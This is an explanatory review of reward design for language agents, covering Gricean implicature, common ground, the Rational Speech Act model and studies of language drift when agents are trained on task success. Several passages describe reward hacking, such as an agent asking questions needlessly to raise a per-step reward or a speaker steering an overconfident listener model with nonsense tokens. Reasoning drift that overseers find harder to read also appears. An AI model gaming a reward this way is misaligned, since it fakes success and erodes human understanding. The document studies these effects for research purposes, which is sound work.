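# Reward design for language agents that must capture speaker intent, inference and shared knowledge

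## Meaning beyond the words, and how a reward trains a speaker

A language agent is a program, today usually a large language model with some tools, that converses with people or other programs to get something done. Developers train such agents partly by reward. A procedure scores each utterance the agent produces, and a learning algorithm makes high-scoring utterances more likely. Reward design is the choice of that scoring procedure. The choice is fairly easy for arithmetic, where a program can check the answer, but harder for conversation, where people leave much of what they mean unsaid and count on the other party to supply it. A score based only on the words, or only on whether a task came out right, can therefore miss much of what makes an utterance helpful.

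In linguistics, semantics is the meaning that words carry by convention. Pragmatics is the part of meaning that depends on context, the speaker's aims and what the participants know.

### A driver out of petrol

In *Logic and Conversation*, the philosopher Grice (1975) imagined a stranded driver who tells a passer-by that he is out of petrol. The passer-by answers, "There is a garage round the corner."

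Taken literally, the answer gives the location of a building, but the passer-by intends to get the driver moving again. The answer also implies that the garage is open, or at least may be, and has petrol to sell. Grice called this an implicature, something a speaker conveys without saying it and the listener works out. The driver works it out by asking what the passer-by must believe for the answer to be relevant. Someone who thought the garage was shut would have no reason to mention it, and nothing suggests that this passer-by is being unhelpful.

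The inference also depends on things neither of them mentions. Both assume that garages sell petrol and that the driver wants to leave, and each expects the other to assume the same. These shared assumptions are their common ground, and the same sentence would convey something else if they changed. For example, if both had watched the garage burn down that morning, the driver would take the answer as a bleak joke.

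An implicature can be false while the sentence is true. If a passer-by tells a driver that there is a garage nearby, knowing that it is closed because it is Sunday, the statement is true but wrongly implies that the garage is open, and the driver makes a wasted trip. The passer-by can cancel this implicature by adding that the garage may be closed. A scoring procedure that checked each statement against the facts would give both answers full marks, even though the first is misleading.

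Grice's explanation was that people expect talk to be cooperative, each contribution fitting the accepted purpose of the exchange. Under that principle he placed four groups of maxims:

- Quantity: give as much information as the purpose requires, and no more.
- Quality: do not say what you believe to be false or lack adequate evidence for.
- Relation: be relevant.
- Manner: be clear, brief and orderly, and avoid ambiguity.

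Listeners expect speakers to follow these maxims, so a speaker can communicate by openly breaking one. Grice's example is a teacher's reference for a philosophy job that praises the candidate's English and regular attendance and says nothing else. The teacher must know more and know that the reader wants it, so the reader concludes that the candidate is no good at philosophy. Grice also thought he had stated his list too narrowly, as if the purpose of talk were the most effective exchange of information, when people also talk to influence what others do.

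### Common ground, and the work of building it

*Common Ground* (Clark, 2025) defines common ground as everything that people know, believe, perceive or assume and also take themselves to have in common. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Ground in Pragmatics* (Geurts, 2024) opens with an example in which Betty emails Fred that she will be in town tomorrow, then sends Barney the same message separately. Both men have the information, but it isn't common ground because neither can rely on the other having it. It would have been common ground if she had emailed them jointly.

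Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, describe how people add to common ground in two phases. The speaker presents an utterance, and the partner then gives evidence of having understood it. In one of their recorded exchanges, a man asks a woman whether she and her husband have a car. She replies "have a car?", he says "yeah", and she then answers no. On their account, the man had not managed to ask his question until she showed that she had understood it. Evidence of understanding can be an acknowledgement such as "uh huh", a fitting next turn, or continued attention. Grounding acts are utterances that build or check common ground in this way, including clarifying questions.

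Partners in a conversation stop clarifying when both believe they have understood each other well enough for current purposes, which Clark and Brennan call the grounding criterion. The criterion is stricter for a telephone number than for gossip. Partners can meet it and still misunderstand each other. *Pragmatics in Language Grounding* (Fried, Tomlin and colleagues, 2022) describes false agreements, in which partners who see different parts of a scene believe they have coordinated when they disagree.

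Researchers disagree about whose effort people try to save in conversation. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986), in *Referring as a collaborative process*, studied pairs settling on a way to refer to something and argued that partners minimise their joint effort, meaning the work both do from the start of a contribution until they mutually accept it. This principle of least collaborative effort explains why speakers so often give a rough description and let the listener help repair it, when composing a perfect one would have taken longer than the repair. Davies (2006) tested the principle against its rivals by deriving hypotheses about behaviour from each and coding a set of dialogues for the effort each participant spent. The results most strongly supported least individual effort, rather than least collaborative effort. It is therefore unsafe to assume that a person, or an agent trained on what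 people wrote, will do extra work to spare a partner.

Clark and Brennan list eleven kinds of cost. The speaker bears the costs of formulating and producing an utterance, the addressee bears those of receiving and understanding it, and both share the rest, such as the cost of changing speakers or repairing a mistake. These costs depend on the medium. In a study they cite, tutors explaining over the telephone how to assemble a pump typically got the student to identify a part before saying what to do with it. Tutors at a keyboard put both steps in one turn, because each change of speaker had a higher cost. A chat assistant can write a page with almost no effort, while its user has to read the page and type out any correction. *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) counts overlong replies, and a division of labour that leaves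 the person to do the aligning, among the known habits that harm grounding with AI models.

They also raise a difficulty with rewarding grounding directly. A person repeats a partner's term for an object after agreeing on it, but a model can repeat the user's term even without common ground, merely because language models tend to repeat words in their context. Their benchmark therefore has a person and a model solve a puzzle that requires them to coordinate their actions.

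(Much of the technical literature uses "grounding" for something else, the linking of text to images or databases. Chandu, Bisk and Black (2021), in *Grounding 'Grounding' in NLP*, trace the split. The word has Clark's sense here.)

### The Rational Speech Act model

Grice's account is in prose, but a reward has to be a number. The Rational Speech Act (RSA) model is the best-known attempt to turn the reasoning it describes into arithmetic. Scontras, Tessler and Franke (2021) set out the model in three layers in *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework*. Here, m is a meaning the speaker might want to convey, u is an utterance, and P(m) is how likely m is before anyone speaks.

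A literal listener, L0, keeps the meanings of which the utterance is true and discards the others:

L0(m | u) ∝ P(m) · true(u, m)

Here true(u, m) is 1 if u is true of m and 0 otherwise, and the sign ∝ means that one rescales the results so that they add up to 1. A pragmatic speaker, S, prefers utterances that would lead this literal listener to the right meaning and that cost little:

S(u | m) ∝ exp(α [log L0(m | u) − C(u)])

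C(u) is the cost of the utterance, for instance its length or the difficulty of retrieving the word. The number α sets how strictly the speaker goes for the best option. At α = 0 the choice is random, and as α grows the speaker settles on the single best utterance. Finally a pragmatic listener, L1, reasons backwards from the utterance to the speaker's likely reason for it:

L1(m | u) ∝ P(m) · S(u | m)

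The speaker's rule reflects three of Grice's maxims. An utterance that is false of m has zero probability (Quality), and utterances score higher if they are more specific (Quantity) or take less effort to produce (Manner).

The standard example has three objects in view: a blue square, a blue circle and a green square. The speaker wants to pick out one of them and may use a single word, "blue", "green", "square" or "circle". All three objects are equally likely, words cost nothing, and α = 1. The literal listener divides belief evenly among the objects that fit the word:

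| Word heard | Blue square | Blue circle | Green square |
|---|---|---|---|
| "blue" | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| "green" | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| "square" | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| "circle" | 0 | 1 | 0 |

With α = 1 and no costs, the speaker's rule reduces to choosing each word in proportion to the literal listener's chance of being right. For the blue circle, "blue" scores 1/2 and "circle" scores 1. Dividing each by their sum, 3/2, gives 1/3 and 2/3. The other objects work the same way:

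| Object meant | "blue" | "green" | "square" | "circle" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue square | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Blue circle | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 2/3 |
| Green square | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |

The pragmatic listener hears "blue". A speaker who meant the blue square would say it with probability 1/2, and one who meant the blue circle with probability 1/3. These sum to 5/6, so the listener gives the square a probability of (1/2) ÷ (5/6) = 0.6 and the circle (1/3) ÷ (5/6) = 0.4. The literal listener gave each 0.5. The extra 0.1 for the square is a small implicature, because a speaker who meant the circle could have said "circle", which would have been clearer.

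Small changes to the assumptions can change that result considerably. With α = 4, the probability of the square rises to about 0.89. If α stays at 1 but "circle" has a cost of log 2 (about 0.69) while the other words still cost nothing, a speaker who means the blue circle is as likely to say "blue" as "circle". The listener then gives each object a probability of 1/2 again, and the implicature disappears. A listener can read something into the absence of a word only if the speaker could easily have said it. Prior expectations can also reverse the original result. If the pragmatic listener thinks the circle is more than one and a half times as likely a topic as the square, the listener will favor the circle on hearing "blue".

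The same model accounts for the textbook implicature from "some" to "not all". In *The Rational Speech Act Framework*, Degen (2023) uses an example in which Alex may have eaten any number of four cookies, and a speaker can report that Alex ate none, some or all of them. A speaker who knows that Alex ate all four says "all" with probability 0.8 and "some" with probability 0.2. On hearing "some", the literal listener assigns a probability of 1/4 to Alex having eaten all four, while the pragmatic listener assigns 1/16. The listener can thus be more or less sure of an implicature, whereas on the older view it is either present or absent.

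Frank and Goodman (2012), in *Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games*, tested whether people reason like this. They showed people sets of objects like those above and had them bet on which word a speaker would use or which object a word referred to. They used common ground as the prior, and measured it by asking a separate group which object a speaker was talking about without telling them the word. The model's predictions correlated with the bets at 0.98 for speakers and 0.99 for listeners.

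Those figures are much weaker evidence about listeners than they appear. In *Reevaluating pragmatic reasoning in language games*, Sikos, Venhuizen and colleagues (2021) pointed out that reasoning about the speaker could single out the intended object in only about 17% of the original items. In most of the others, either the word alone identified the object or nothing could. Across three new experiments, RSA fitted no better than a literal listener model that used only word meaning and the measured prior. Speakers did choose informative words, but listeners rarely took that into account. These were single-trial web games with no surrounding conversation, so they reveal little about how a friend would interpret a hint. But they do show that a listener model can match people's average choices very closely even when people don't reason as the model does, and some training schemes take their reward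 from such a model.

RSA has two other limits that matter for agents. First, someone has to list the utterances the speaker might have used, which is easy with four words but impractical by hand for open conversation. *Computational models of pragmatic reasoning with flexible generation of meaning and expression* (2026) uses a language model to propose these alternatives. Second, the basic model covers only a single utterance, and its cost term counts only the speaker's effort. *PleaSQLarify* (2026), a system for querying databases in ordinary language, combines RSA with step-by-step repair in Clark's manner, so a user can start with a vague request and add detail only where ambiguity remains.

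### How a reward changes what a model says

RSA describes a speaker who already knows how the listener will react. Training has to produce such a speaker from trial and error. Call the model under training the policy, π(u | c): a rule that gives each possible utterance u a probability in context c. The policy produces an utterance, a procedure returns a reward R, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal parameters, θ. The oldest such algorithm for policies of this kind is REINFORCE, a policy gradient method, and its update is short:

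change in θ ∝ (R − b) · ∇ log π(u | c)

The symbol ∇ log π(u | c) is the direction to move the parameters to make u more probable. The baseline b is usually the average reward, so training makes an utterance more likely if its reward was above average and less likely if it was below.

Suppose a policy has to refer to the blue circle and begins by using "blue" and "circle" half the time each. Its partner is the literal listener, and the reward is 1 when the partner picks the right object and 0 otherwise. "Circle" always earns 1 and "blue" earns 1 half the time, so the average reward is 0.75. Relative to that baseline, "circle" earns 0.25 more and "blue" earns 0.25 less on average. With enough updates, the policy says "circle" every time. This result is sensible here only because the listener's understanding of the word is fixed. If the listener is a second model that learns alongside the speaker,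 any string on which the two converge earns the same reward, and their language can move away from human usage (language drift).

The usual brake is a KL penalty, after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Training then maximises

average R − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where π₀ is the original language model and β sets the strength of the brake. The best possible policy under this objective has a simple form:

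π(u | c) ∝ π₀(u | c) · exp(R / β)

In the circle example, where π₀ gives each option probability 0.5, the probability of "circle" rises to about 0.62 with β = 1 and about 0.99 with β = 0.1. If the reward is instead the logarithm of the listener's probability of being right, β = 1 gives exactly 2/3, the same as the RSA speaker. The penalty keeps wording close to what π₀ would have produced, including its flaws. For example, if π₀ almost never asks clarifying questions, they need a large reward to become common.

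Open conversation usually has no correct object to pick, so developers rely on human judgments. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare two replies to the same prompt. Developers fit a reward model r to their choices, typically so that the probability of preferring reply A to reply B is σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ converts any difference into a number between 0 and 1. They then train the policy on the learned reward, normally with a KL penalty. Two variants are common. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model and trains the policy directly on the comparisons, raising the probability of the preferred reply relative to the rejected one, with both measured against π₀. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) samples several replies to the same prompt and scores each against the group's average, which replaces the baseline b.

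None of these algorithms determines what should be rewarded. A success reward depends only on whether the task was done or the listener chose correctly. In a long conversation, this creates a credit assignment problem, because one number at the end has to be divided among dozens of utterances, including the careless ones. A process reward scores individual steps, such as a single question, which gives a clearer signal but also gives the policy more to exploit. An agent rewarded for each grounding act may learn to ask after every sentence whether the user has followed. This is reward hacking, in which the measured reward goes up without the behaviour it was meant to encourage.

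### Four questions about a reward

Put an agent in the passer-by's place and the decisions a designer faces become fairly concrete.

The reward could score the understanding of the driver, of a paid rater who reads the exchange afterwards and doesn't need petrol, of a listener model, or of another agent in training. The further that person or model is from the driver's situation, the more the reward depends on whether they share the driver's common ground.

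The timing of the reward also matters. The driver thanks the agent at once and finds the pumps locked five minutes later, so a reward measured at the time of the thanks gives the misleading answer full credit.

If the reward doesn't penalize length, the agent loses nothing by listing every garage in the county, and the driver has to listen. If the reward penalizes each word, the agent may first drop the clause about closing time. The penalty also affects interpretation. When a fuller answer carries a high penalty, a listener can conclude less from a short one, as the example with the penalized word "circle" showed.

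The last question is whether anyone tested the trained agent with real people. A policy trained with a simulated driver learns what satisfies the simulation. If the simulated driver never walks to the garage round the corner, the agent can get a perfect training score for recommending it even when it is closed.

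## Translation and picture games: rewarding success alone changes the language

When two agents earn a reward for finishing a task together, their results can improve while the language between them deteriorates. Bargaining agents showed signs of this in 2017, but the change was hard to measure because a negotiation has no correct wording to compare the agents' English with. In *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019) measured language drift throughout training by using translation, which has reference wordings.

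### A relay from French to German

In their game, agent A reads a French sentence and writes an English message. Agent B sees only the message and writes German. Lee and colleagues first trained each agent separately on translated TED talks, so A began by writing ordinary English. They then trained the pair on captions for about 30,000 pictures, rewarding A for the German at the far end:

R = log p_B(correct German | English message)

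Here p_B is the probability that B assigns to the correct German sentence after reading A's message. A learned by REINFORCE. B learned at the same time from the correct German, so it kept adjusting to changes in A's messages. The researchers used the English captions only to check how A's English had changed.

They scored both languages with BLEU, which runs from 0 to 100 and measures how many words and short phrases a translation shares with a reference translation.

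| Training | English BLEU | German BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the TED talks | 27.18 | 16.30 |
| B only, with A frozen | 27.18 | 22.37 |
| Both agents, success reward only | 12.38 | 24.51 |
| Success plus a picture term | 14.20 | 26.23 |
| Success plus a language-model term | 21.63 | 26.88 |
| Success plus both terms | 23.65 | 27.87 |

With the success reward alone, the German score rose about 8 points and the English score fell almost 15. Training B while A stayed frozen (second row) gained 6 of those 8 points with no drift, so letting A's English drift added about two points to the German score.

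The messages became odd. For a sentence about an old man in a black jacket, A wrote "a old teaching black watching on the table", then repeated "table" several times. B still produced a German sentence about an older man in black looking at a table. In one run, A wrote "punk" in 15 of the 35 test captions that mentioned a child. Nothing in the training data connects the two words, so the link must have developed during the game.

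A also had no incentive to end a sentence and tended to send the same word over and over, so the researchers capped each message at the length of the French original.

### Why fluent English can still lose the meaning

The last three rows of the table come from extra terms in A's reward. One rewards messages that look like English:

R = log p_B(correct German | message) + β₁ · log p_LM(message)

p_LM is the probability that a separate language model, trained on human text, gives the message. The other term, β₂ · log p_G(picture | message), rewards messages from which an image-search model can find the picture that the caption describes.

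The language-model term reversed most of the drop in English BLEU. With a model trained on Wikipedia, the score rose from 12.38 to 21.63, and with models trained on picture captions it reached about 25. Adding the picture term brought the best version to 26.24, close to the score before the game.

The fluency term can't ensure that the English matches the French, because p_LM depends on the message alone. "Democracy is a political system" gets the same fluency score whether the French was about politics or elephants. The agent trained with the fluency term made milder errors of this kind. On the black-jacket sentence, it wrote about an old man "in a jacket" and left out the color. On a test set, the share of words like "a" and "the" that it reproduced correctly rose from 57% to 72%, while the share of adjectives fell from 32% to 21%. Adding the picture term brought adjectives back to 33%.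 Used alone, the picture term did little to improve the English, presumably because an image-search model can match a jumble of the right words to the right picture.

The German was better in every version that kept the English close to normal than with the success reward alone. Lee and colleagues suggest that the extra terms reduce the number of codes the agents have to search. But no person had to read or act on any of these messages, and BLEU doesn't measure whether someone would have understood them.

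### Two pictures and a human listener

*Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman, 2020) describes a game in which people had to act on a speaker's messages. The speaker and a listener both see two cartoon scenes, but only the speaker knows which is the target. The speaker writes a message and the listener picks a scene. The reward is 1 for the right choice and −1 for the wrong one.

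During training the listener was a model. A joint listener learned alongside the speaker, as B did in the translation game. A fixed listener learned beforehand from human captions that distinguished the two scenes, and then stayed frozen. For the final test the researchers collected 400 human choices per speaker. These are the results for speakers trained with a joint listener, on pairs of similar scenes:

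| Speaker | Success with its partner | Success with people |
|---|---|---|
| Code invented from scratch | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| Captioning model, no reward training | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Captioning model, trained on the reward | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| The same, with a KL penalty | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Noisy-channel reranker | 0.83 | 0.86 |

People could predictably only guess at the invented code, since it started from 100 meaningless symbols. The middle rows are more worrying because training a captioning model on the reward made it less useful to people than leaving it alone, and a KL penalty recovered less than half of the lost usefulness. These two speakers saw only the target scene, which limited what they could gain from the game but doesn't explain why they became worse than the original model.

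The reranker keeps the reward away from the wording. A frozen captioning model drafts 20 captions of the target, and a second model, the only part of the speaker that the reward changes, chooses among them:

π(s | scenes, t) ∝ p(t | s, scenes) · p(s | target scene)

The first factor is the speaker's estimate of how likely a listener is to pick target t after reading sentence s. The second is how likely the captioning model was to write s. The rule closely resembles the speaker in the RSA model, except that RSA starts with a given listener and this speaker learns its model of the listener from the reward. It scored 0.86 with people, almost matching the 0.87 of a simple rule that picked the most distinctive caption people had written for the scene.

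A reranker can only choose from the drafts it gets, though. Lazaridou and colleagues expected it to do poorly with a general-purpose language model whose drafts might not fit the situation.

### Structural, semantic and pragmatic drift

They also sorted language drift into three kinds.

Structural drift is loss of grammar and fluency. The captioning model trained on the reward without a KL penalty produced "it is camping camping" and continued in the same way. This drift is easy to detect from the log probability a language model assigns to the text, which averaged about −9 for the untrained captioner and −442 for the one trained without the penalty.

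Semantic drift is a change in what words refer to, such as using "punk" for "child". One reranker's output described a tent as being in the tree when it was on the ground. A language model that also takes the target picture as input can detect this drift because it assigns false descriptions a low probability.

In pragmatic drift, the sentences stay fluent and true, but the trained partner interprets them differently than a person would. Checking the text for grammar or against the picture won't detect this, so Lazaridou and colleagues used the gap between success with the partner and success with people as a rough measure.

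To isolate pragmatic drift, they had a reranker choose only from captions that people had written about the target, so every message was true and in good English. They then used the reward to train more and more of the two agents, while the joint listener kept learning.

| What the reward could change | Success with partner | Success with people |
|---|---|---|
| The speaker's choice of caption | 0.88 | 0.92 |
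| That, plus the speaker's vision | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| That, plus the listener's vision | 0.96 | 0.88 |

In one test the speaker wrote "Mike has a hat". Mike had a hat in both scenes, and a cooperative speaker would have mentioned it only if it distinguished them. The person had to guess, but the trained listener picked the right scene. The sentence may have come to mean that Mike's hat was yellow, or even that the target's pixels were darker.

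The human score in this table falls only from 0.92 to 0.88, which is near the limit of what sampling error could produce if each figure rests on 400 choices, as in the main test. The partner's simultaneous rise to 0.96 is harder to attribute to sampling error. The experiment therefore supports the claim that success with a partner overstates human understanding more strongly than the claim that the training made people understand less.

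A frozen listener can't develop a code together with the speaker, and training against one did help some speakers. The reranker that had put the tent in a tree improved from 0.81 to 0.86 with people, but from 0.81 to 0.93 with the frozen listener. The listener had predicted this reranker's success with people accurately before the training, but afterwards it overestimated that success by seven points.

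### How two learners settle on a private code

*Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift* (Jacob, Lewis and Andreas, 2021) reduces joint training to a game small enough to solve exactly. An instructor sees a triangle or a square and sends "push red" or "push blue". An executor sees only the message and pushes a button. Both earn a reward of 1 if the executor pushes red for a triangle or blue for a square.

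The reward depends on the shape and the button but not on the message, so the agents earn the full reward whether they both use the words as in English or both swap their meanings.

Let x be the probability that the instructor sends "push red" for a triangle and "push blue" for a square. Let y be the probability that the executor pushes the button the message names. The average reward is

xy + (1 − x)(1 − y)

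Its slope is 2y − 1 with respect to x and 2x − 1 with respect to y. Each agent therefore moves towards English only while the other follows English more than half the time. The two slopes add up to 2(x + y − 1), so x + y keeps rising if it starts above 1 and keeps falling if it starts below 1.

Suppose the executor has learned some English, with y = 0.6, while the instructor starts at x = 0.3. The sum is 0.9, which is below 1, so training takes the pair to x = 0 and y = 0. The average reward rises from 0.46 to the maximum of 1, but the executor now pushes blue whenever the message is "push red", even though its y started above 0.5.

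The remedy is to have the same executor serve a second instructor whose game has the opposite rule, blue for a triangle and red for a square. Swapping the words would then help one instructor exactly as much as it hurt the other. The slope for y is now 2(x₁ − x₂), which is zero at first if the two instructors start out alike. Each instructor does best by adapting to the executor, which already knows some English (y = 0.6), so x₁ rises and x₂ falls. This makes the slope positive, and y rises to 1. Jacob and colleagues proved that an executor that starts with y above one half never drifts in this setup, wherever the instructors start.

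The proof covers agents described by a single number each. A more realistic experiment used MiniRTS, a strategy game in which an instructor gives commands such as "attack with dragon" and an executor controls an army. The instructor could use only 500 common commands that people had written, so the meanings of commands could drift but not their grammar. The multitask version trained one executor with three instructors, each playing under different rules about which units beat which.

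Multitask training reduced drift but did not eliminate it. The researchers measured how often the executor built a different unit from the one the command named, then summed these mismatch probabilities across units. The total was 2.98 after ordinary joint training and 1.98 after multitask training. One frequent mismatch was building spearmen when the command named swordsmen. Spearmen are slightly stronger, so an executor that made this error tended to win more.

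The jointly trained executor won 65.7% of its games with its own instructor and 48.4% with an instructor that had only imitated people. The multitask executor won 76.5% and 60.7%. Both lost roughly 16 or 17 points in the switch, so the multitask executor's higher score with the imitation-only instructor does not clearly show that it kept shared meanings better. The mismatch totals are better evidence on drift.

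### Reteaching the language as it drifts

*Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* (Lu, Singhal and colleagues, 2020) presents a method that needs only one task, whereas multitask training needs several that use the same words. The method copies the current agent and briefly trains the copy, called the teacher, on the success reward. The teacher then writes messages for many training cases. The original agent, called the student, trains for a limited number of steps to imitate these messages, and the improved student becomes the starting point for the next round.

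The short lesson filters out irregular habits. The student picks up a regular pattern quickly because it shows up in many examples. A habit such as writing "punk" for "child" in some captions but not others should take longer to learn, and much of it gets lost. In most rounds, a separate language model assigned a higher probability to the student's English than to its teacher's, which fits this explanation. In a simpler game with artificial words, the language got worse when the student copied the teacher's full probabilities for longer, which also fits.

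In the French–English–German game, the method raised German by 12.6 BLEU points and kept English at its starting level. Ordinary joint training raised German by 11.32 points but lowered English by 10.2. Lu and colleagues also tried mixing the original human translations back into training, but when they used enough to stop the drift, German scored 0.9 to 3.6 points lower than with their own method.

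The tendency to drift persisted. When the researchers stopped the teacher–student cycle after 20,000, 40,000 or 60,000 steps and continued training on the reward alone, the English soon began to deteriorate while the German kept improving. The cycle therefore has to run for as long as the reward training does.

It's also unclear whether it would help with pragmatic drift. The evaluation compared messages with human captions, scored their fluency, and checked whether an image-search model could find the picture. "Mike has a hat" would probably pass the first two and might well pass the third. The sentence is also regular English, so a filter against irregular habits would not obviously remove it.

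### Can success teach a language?

All of these methods try to preserve English that the agents learned before the game. Stöpler, Asadli and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Developmentally Plausible Rewards*, asked whether communicative success could help a model learn the language in the first place, as feedback from adults may help a child. A speaker model summarises a passage. A frozen listener model reads the summary and has to answer a question about the passage. The speaker's score is

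(1 − λ) · (overlap of the listener's answer with the correct answer) − λ · (summary length ÷ passage length)

The number λ sets the penalty for each word. At λ = 0, the speaker increased its reward mainly by writing longer summaries, which grew from about half the length of the passage to over 70%. In a preliminary run, one model copied the whole passage. With a high penalty, the summaries lost their function words ("the", "of", "to"). Keeping them would have earned little reward, since removing such words from the original passages had barely affected the listener's answers.

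The researchers also tried a penalty based on how improbable the summary was to the listener. This discouraged strange phrasing as well as length, and most of the telegraphic effect disappeared.

None of these versions improved the speaker's grammar. When the researchers trained a speaker from scratch, the reward never rose and the output became nonsense. When they started from a trained model, it made no fewer grammatical errors and scored no higher on BLiMP, which tests whether a model prefers the grammatical sentence in a pair. This is fairly weak evidence against the general idea, because the model had only 60 million parameters, training lasted 240 steps, and the BLiMP scores were close to chance before training. The effect of the cost term on style is much clearer.

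### Drift in current language models

Developers still train models together in much the same way. In *Reinforcement Learning of Communication in a Mesh of Small Language Models*, Turkcan (2026) trains agents to write each other hints on maths problems. A hint earns more reward the more listeners it moves from a wrong answer to a right one. The same weights write the hints and the revised answers, so training changes speaker and listener together. With 32 agents, one of the models reached an accuracy of 0.660 with hints from the untrained model and 0.722 after training. A KL penalty keeps the wording close to the original model's, but the paper evaluates accuracy, without human readers.

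Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, measured drift in the reasoning that a model writes before its answer, when training rewards only the final answer. They define drift as the average KL divergence of the model's text from human text and prove that this reward places no limit on it. Supervised training on worked examples does limit drift, because the model has to stay close to the examples.

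They then trained three small models on school maths, using reward training and supervised training separately, and had other models guess each answer from part of the reasoning. For Llama and Gemma, the reasoning was harder to follow after reward training than after supervised training. Qwen showed no such difference. It could already solve many of the problems, and about two thirds of its improvement came from learning to stop writing once it had answered. Llama or Gemma models from separate reward-training runs also had more trouble following each other's reasoning than models from separate supervised runs did. As in the triangle-and-square game, the reward didn't determine which code a model developed.

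Sullivan and Koller also prove that any fixed limit on drift lowers the highest reward a model could reach. The theorem is about the best possible model and doesn't specify the size of the loss. In the translation game, where training was finite and the search was hard, constraints on the English still improved the German.

Users of coding agents call a related style "Claudish". The University of Waterloo's *Q and A with the Experts* describes it as compact technical English that newcomers find surprisingly hard to read. Sullivan and Koller give the example "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land", meaning only owners can merge. Reward training may have produced this style, but the examples don't establish that.

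Even without training in the game, models can communicate better with each other than with people. In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (Jones, Lombardi and colleagues, 2026), pairs described abstract figures to each other over 50 rounds. Two copies of GPT-5 improved from 56% to 99% accuracy and two people from 81% to 93%, but mixed pairs improved only from 54% to about 70%. The GPT-5 pairs used long geometric descriptions, while people quickly settled on short comparisons such as "the ice skater". When GPT-5 was instructed to write short comparisons too, its messages became as brief as people's, but mixed pairs still did worse than two people. *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models* (2026) likewise found that models often understood each other's invented descriptions better than people did.

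These gaps make pragmatic drift harder to measure. If a model understands its own copy better than a person does before training, a gap after training may not be due to the reward. Researchers need to measure how well both the model and people understand the copy, before and after training.

However, models can learn shorthand that people understand. In *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues (2025) trained a speaker in repeated picture games with a listener model that they did not train alongside it. For each picture, they sampled four descriptions and taught the speaker to prefer the shortest one that worked. Over a game with people, descriptions of photographs became 41% shorter and success rose by about 15%. A speaker trained on success alone was more accurate overall, but its messages grew 7% longer over the game. Training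 on brevity alone also shortened the messages but made the speaker worse at conveying its meaning.

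## Describing an object: rewarding a speaker through a model of the listener

An RSA speaker has to compare all the descriptions it could give, which is impractical with a real vocabulary, and it has to repeat the comparison for every new scene. In *Learning to refer informatively by amortizing pragmatic reasoning*, White, Mu and Goodman (2020) instead trained a speaker with a model of a listener so that it learned to give informative descriptions. Once trained, the speaker produces a description directly, without comparing alternatives.

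### RSA's utility as a reward

In their game, speaker and listener see three images and the speaker has to identify one of them. White and colleagues first trained a listener on existing descriptions and froze it. They then trained the speaker to minimise

loss = −log L0(t | images, u) + λ · (length of u)

L0 is the probability that the listener assigns to the target t after reading the description u, and λ is the cost per word, set to 0.01. Reversing the signs gives a reward of log L0 minus the cost, the same quantity that RSA puts inside its exponential.

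The logarithm gives the speaker more to learn from than a success reward does. Suppose the listener gives the target a probability of 0.45 after one description and 0.05 after another, and picks the wrong image both times. A success reward is 0 for both, but the logarithms are about −0.8 and −3.0, so training can favor the first description. White and colleagues also sent the training signal back through the listener's network, which gave the speaker a separate correction for each word.

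They also trained a second speaker by REINFORCE on a plain success reward. In a game with color patches, which people had described using about 1,400 different words, the first speaker reached 94% accuracy and the success-only speaker failed to learn. In a simpler game with colored shapes, the success-only speaker did no better than a captioning model that ignored the other two images. The speakers differed in their reward and in how that reward reached the words, so the experiment doesn't show which difference mattered more.

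The first speaker also adjusted to the scene, using longer descriptions when a listener needed both the color and the shape. But White and colleagues measured its success only with listener models. These were trained on separate data, which guards against a code that works with only one listener. However, the speaker scored higher with them than the people who wrote the original color descriptions, which is a reason to doubt the listener models. A language model assigned low probability to much of the speaker's wording, and the researchers couldn't tell whether it was merely unconventional or would confuse a person.

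### Listeners that are too confident

Even when the listener is frozen, a speaker can find strings that lead it to the right object without describing that object. Wang, White and colleagues (2021) showed in *Calibrate your listeners! Robust communication-based training for pragmatic speakers* that the success in the shapes game had depended on its vocabulary of 15 words. They repeated the training with the roughly 51,000 tokens (words and pieces of words) of the language model GPT-2. In new games, the new speaker succeeded 94% of the time with the listener it had trained with, but 36% of the time with a listener it had not trained with, when guessing would give 33%. Only 1% of the tokens it used came from the game's descriptions of shapes and colors.

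The listener was trained only on sensible descriptions, but it also gave confident answers to nonsense. Wang and colleagues replaced it with the average of up to 30 listeners, each trained on different data. These listeners give similar answers to "red square" but different answers to nonsense, so nonsense no longer gets much reward. As they added listeners, the gap between familiar and new listeners closed, but the share of tokens from the game's vocabulary rose to only 48%.

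A speaker can exploit a flawed listener without any reward training. In *Scalable pragmatic communication via self-supervision*, Hu, Levy and Zaslavsky (2021) learned the meanings of color words from single patches, then applied ordinary RSA reasoning to those meanings. For one patch that a person had called "gray", the RSA speaker chose "blue". Hu and colleagues suggest that "blue" described the patch poorly but separated it further from the other two patches. All their pragmatic speakers matched people's word choices less often than a literal speaker did.

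### Rewarding where a listener looks

All of these rewards depend on the listener's reaction to a complete description, but a person starts searching for the object before the sentence is over. *Learning to Refer from Estimated Listener Gaze* (Wright and Suhr, 2026) bases its reward on that search. The speaker is Molmo-7B-D, a model that takes pictures and text as input. It gets a photograph with a box around one object and has to describe the object to a listener who can't see the box.

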